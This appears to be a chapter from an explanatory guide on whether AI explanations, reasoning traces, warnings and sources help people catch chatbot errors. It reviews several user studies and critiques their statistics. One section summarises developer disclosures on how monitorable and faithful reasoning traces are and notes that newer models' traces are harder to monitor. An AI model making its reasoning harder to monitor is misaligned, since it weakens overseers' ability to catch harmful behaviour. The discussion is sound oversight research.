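Researchers can check such descriptions by using internal activity whose meaning they already know. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a chosen concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So models can sometimes report on their internal activity, but far too unreliably for users to depend on what a chatbot tells them about itself.

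All these methods require access to a model's internal values. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer and anyone it authorizes have that access. The methods also require specialist skill, and tracing even a short prompt can take hours. They are therefore tools for developers and auditors, who might use them to check whether a shopping chatbot responds to a brand's name instead of comparing products. The councillor could benefit from such an audit, but she can't run one on her summary before the vote.

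### What developers disclose about traces

Users who can't test traces themselves have to depend on what developers publish. Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on five points:

- whether qualified outsiders can see raw traces and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the traces are
- how faithful they are
- how often a monitoring system catches harmful behaviour
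- how much access to the trace improves that monitoring

All three companies report fully on the last point and only partly on the other four. They also define and measure the five points differently, so a buyer can't use the published scores to decide which company's traces are most reliable. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, because the current disclosures rest largely on the companies' own tests.

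In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning traces of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, were substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though it considers its traces legible and informative. These disclosures are voluntary and mainly concern whether a monitor can catch a model doing something harmful. A company could score well on that and still have no figures on how often the reasoning summary shown with a book recommendation omits the remark that decided the recommendation.

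## Whether an explanation helps the user catch errors

Suppose the chatbot's reasoning summary had been accurate and had mentioned the friend's opinion. The man would know why the chatbot recommended Book A, but he might be no better at telling a good recommendation from a bad one. An explanation helps users catch errors if it leads them to accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. It can make people trust a system more, or agree with it more often, without helping them catch errors.

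### Why more agreement is the wrong measure

Suppose a program reads 90 of 100 mammograms correctly. Without an explanation, a radiologist accepts 70% of its outputs, right or wrong. With one kind of explanation, she accepts 90% of them, right or wrong. With another kind, she catches most of the program's errors but is no more likely to accept its correct outputs.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions |
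|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 | 7 | 66 |
| Explanation that persuades | 81 | 9 | 82 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 63 | 2 | 71 |

With the persuasive explanation, she makes 16 more correct decisions, but she also accepts more of the program's mistakes than before. Because the program is usually right, almost anything that encourages her to agree with it will have this effect. As in the earlier example, she would do even better by following the program every time, but then she would catch none of its errors. To find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers have to report separately how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

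### Explaining answers that people can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati measured both rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

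The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
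|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They made correct judgements 60.4% of the time, the same as the two-sided group. The summary group also did better than the answer-only group on both counts.

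The last column shows what the researchers call "false trust". They write that traces and explanations increased it, but it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute that to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, which is unconvincing because the other groups came from the same pool of people.

The two-sided explanation had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. The percentages correspond to 45 of 96 wrong answers accepted with arguments on both sides and 52 of 96 with none. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 21 percentage points fewer to 7 points more. Each person made several judgements, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Reliably detecting a difference this large would have taken around 180 people in each group. The main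 text reports no tests of statistical significance.

If the results did hold up, the best kind of explanation would depend on how accurate the AI was. Suppose it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment. For every 100 answers, people who saw arguments on both sides would accept about one fewer wrong answer than those who saw only the argument in favour, but they would reject nearly six more right ones. Showing both sides would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

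Participants also misjudged which explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding this 83% of the time, and the trace 56.5% of the time. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the argument afterwards, given only the question and the answer.

### When two verdicts match

The pattern that Palod and colleagues describe appeared more clearly in a larger experiment than in their own. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system built on GPT-5.1 judged each price from the car's photographs and specifications, and judged 75% of them correctly. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or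 all of these.

People who saw only the overall verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. Those who saw everything followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. They decided correctly 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the first group, but they would have reached 75% by always following the system. Most of the improvement depended on the system being right so often. If it had been right half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, correct decisions would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%.

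Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two verdicts matched. In those cases, people followed more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but also more of the wrong advice (75.0%, up from 62.5%). A match was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

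Showing the verdicts had almost no effect when they differed. Such a disagreement might be a useful warning in other systems, but participants could not find out whether it was one here, because nobody told them which of their decisions had been correct.

Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement on average. Another meta-analysis, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

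### Warnings and sources

A general warning is easy to add to a chatbot but may not change what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers. In one, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no detectable effect on whether they took its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

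More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more errors, in three tasks, after reading about the kinds of case an AI system tended to get wrong. The clerk found that the chatbot often misread figures in scanned tables, and should therefore tell the councillors this instead of reminding them that chatbots can be wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a disclaimer with two stronger measures, using law-school admission test questions and numerical estimates. One measure highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The other left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the advice. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), the stronger measures reduced overreliance, but they often took extra time and didn't reliably improve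 people's ability to rely on the right advice and reject the rest. A person who becomes more suspicious of all advice will catch more errors but also reject more good answers.

Sources seem to be better than explanations at making people doubt wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and noticeable inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. People also thought answers with explanations were better and asked fewer follow-up questions about them.

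It is less clear why sources help, since most people don't open them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe a question-answering experiment in which listing sources reduced overreliance, although participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that participants may have responded more to the sources' credibility than to their content. The experimenters had checked that those sources were accurate, but in practice the linked page often doesn't support the claim. If people respond to a respected name in the same way then, a citation could mislead them.

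### Evidence on the same page

Warren and colleagues tested what people do when they don't have to follow a link. They gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could click a box to read the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. This difference of about 38 percentage points is much larger than any in the exam experiment, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Every participant had access to the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference was due to the documents.

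When participants in this study already had the evidence, adding a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty had no significant effect on how often they used right or wrong verdicts. But only 55% to 57% of those with an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one. An explanation may therefore save time, but some people will read it instead of the evidence.

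Some misleading cues still influenced people who had the evidence. Participants used 63% of the verdicts that the system presented with high certainty and 47% of those it presented with low certainty, although half of the verdicts in each group were wrong. Some participants also judged a document reliable because it contained statistics, without knowing its source.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a system that goes further by matching individual claims. It splits both an AI answer and the papers behind it into separate claims, marks unsupported claims in the answer, and shows which of the papers' claims the answer left out. A tool like this might have alerted the councillor to the 40 houses downstream.

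Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration, once with PaperTrail and once with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to their sources. Their average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the ordinary interface. But they left about as much of the draft unchanged with either one. On a scale where 1 means no edits, reliance averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

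Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour. They suggest that participants had doubts but lacked the time or energy to act on them. Participants did rate PaperTrail as harder to use. But the study measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they corrected. Someone who fixed the one wrong number in a 300-word draft would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The experiment therefore shows that lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but not whether PaperTrail helped anyone find a mistake.

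### Checking in real conversations

People in an experiment know they are being studied, and may check more than they would at home. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed real chatbot conversations that users had made public or agreed to share. They found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

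Users may have checked some of the other 71% too. The records don't include clicks on links or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up an answer and found it correct would seem to have accepted it without checking. But some of the 28.7% were weak checks, such as asking "Are you sure?", which only sends the question back to the system that gave the answer.

Checking also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned the chatbot about 71% of the time or more. These made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. One possible reason is that an error is easier to notice when a program doesn't run than when a paragraph is badly argued.

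The answers often gave users little to check. A program detected references to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of them, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the program was right in only about two thirds of the cases the researchers examined, and some records had lost their links. Still, a user who reads "according to an official report" without a link or title learns only that the chatbot claims to have a source.

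### Making a check cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations help mainly when people can use them to check the answer, which would help explain the mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who studied people solving mazes with an AI's help, similarly argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain.

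Under the clerk's checking rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, a useful explanation must lower *c*, the cost of a check, or raise *d*, the chance that the check catches an error.

| Output | Explanation | Check it makes possible | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take exit B" from a maze | A line from the start to exit B | See whether the line crosses a wall | Whether there is a shorter route |
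| "The wall will cost £12 million" | The page number in the report | Read the page | Whether the engineers' estimate is right, and what the summary left out |
| A mammogram score of 10 | The region that contributed most | Look closely at that region | Whether the woman has cancer, and whether the program missed something elsewhere |

A maze is the ideal case of an explanation helping a user catch errors. If the AI draws a line along its route, the user can check the answer in seconds instead of solving the maze herself, and she doesn't need to know how the AI found the route. An explanation can help in this way even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer. If a language model writes out a correct proof after reaching its answer by some other method, a mathematician can still check the proof.

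The page number works nearly as well for the councillor. Suppose it cuts the time she needs to check the cost from 5 minutes to 1. With the same 600-minute loss as before, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.2% instead of 1%. This holds only if the page number is right, and it won't help her find anything the summary leaves out.

An explanation of the mammogram score helps the radiologist much less. She can look at the region, but only further tests will show whether it is cancer. The explanation can still sometimes expose an error by giving her a reason to doubt the score, for instance if it shows that the program relied on a metal marker or an old scar.

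A persuasive explanation can also make checking less effective. Suppose the chatbot's fluent argument for the £12 million lets the councillor finish her check in 2 minutes, but makes her so trusting that she catches only 20% of errors. The check would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above 2 ÷ (0.2 × 600), or about 1.7%. This 2-minute check is a worse use of her time than the 5-minute check was.

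Much of the evidence fits the proposal. The separate verdicts on used cars gave people nothing to check against the car itself and didn't help them catch errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem did best with no explanation, judging 80% of answers correctly, though few participants said this. The fact-checkers had documents to read and rejected most of the wrong verdicts.

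Other results are harder to reconcile with the proposal that sources help by making checking take less effort. Sources helped people who mostly didn't open them, and PaperTrail, which was designed to make checking easier, didn't change how much people edited. Perhaps PaperTrail didn't lower the total effort, since people found it harder to use and still had to rewrite the draft themselves. To test the proposal properly, researchers would have to measure how long each check took and how many errors it caught. Blanchard and colleagues found that few studies measure checking directly.

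### Using an explanation well

A user should decide what she thinks before she sees the AI's answer, if she can. Researchers call interfaces that make people do this *cognitive forcing*. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces overreliance but takes more effort, so it makes most sense for important decisions. The radiologist can record her own reading of the scan first. The councillor can't have an opinion about a report she hasn't read, but her list of what would decide her vote serves much the same purpose.

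Next, she should ask for the case against the answer as well as the case for it. The evidence that this helps is still weak, but asking takes little time. A chatbot can produce objections to anything, so she has to consider whether each one is specific enough to check. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the case against one correct answer included the point that a mathematical property "might be misapplied", which applies to almost any calculation and doesn't identify a mistake. "The cost estimate may be uncertain" has the same problem. "The estimate on page 47 leaves out repairs" is more useful because she can check that page.

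She should then check the source, at least for the claims that would change her vote. If the chatbot mentions experts or a study but gives no reference she can find, she should treat the claim as unsourced.

Finally, she should disregard how clear and fluent the explanation is. When participants in the exam experiment found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Feeling that they understood the AI made them more willing to accept its answer but no better at judging it. If the councillor hasn't checked anything in an explanation, reading it has given her no more reason to believe the answer.
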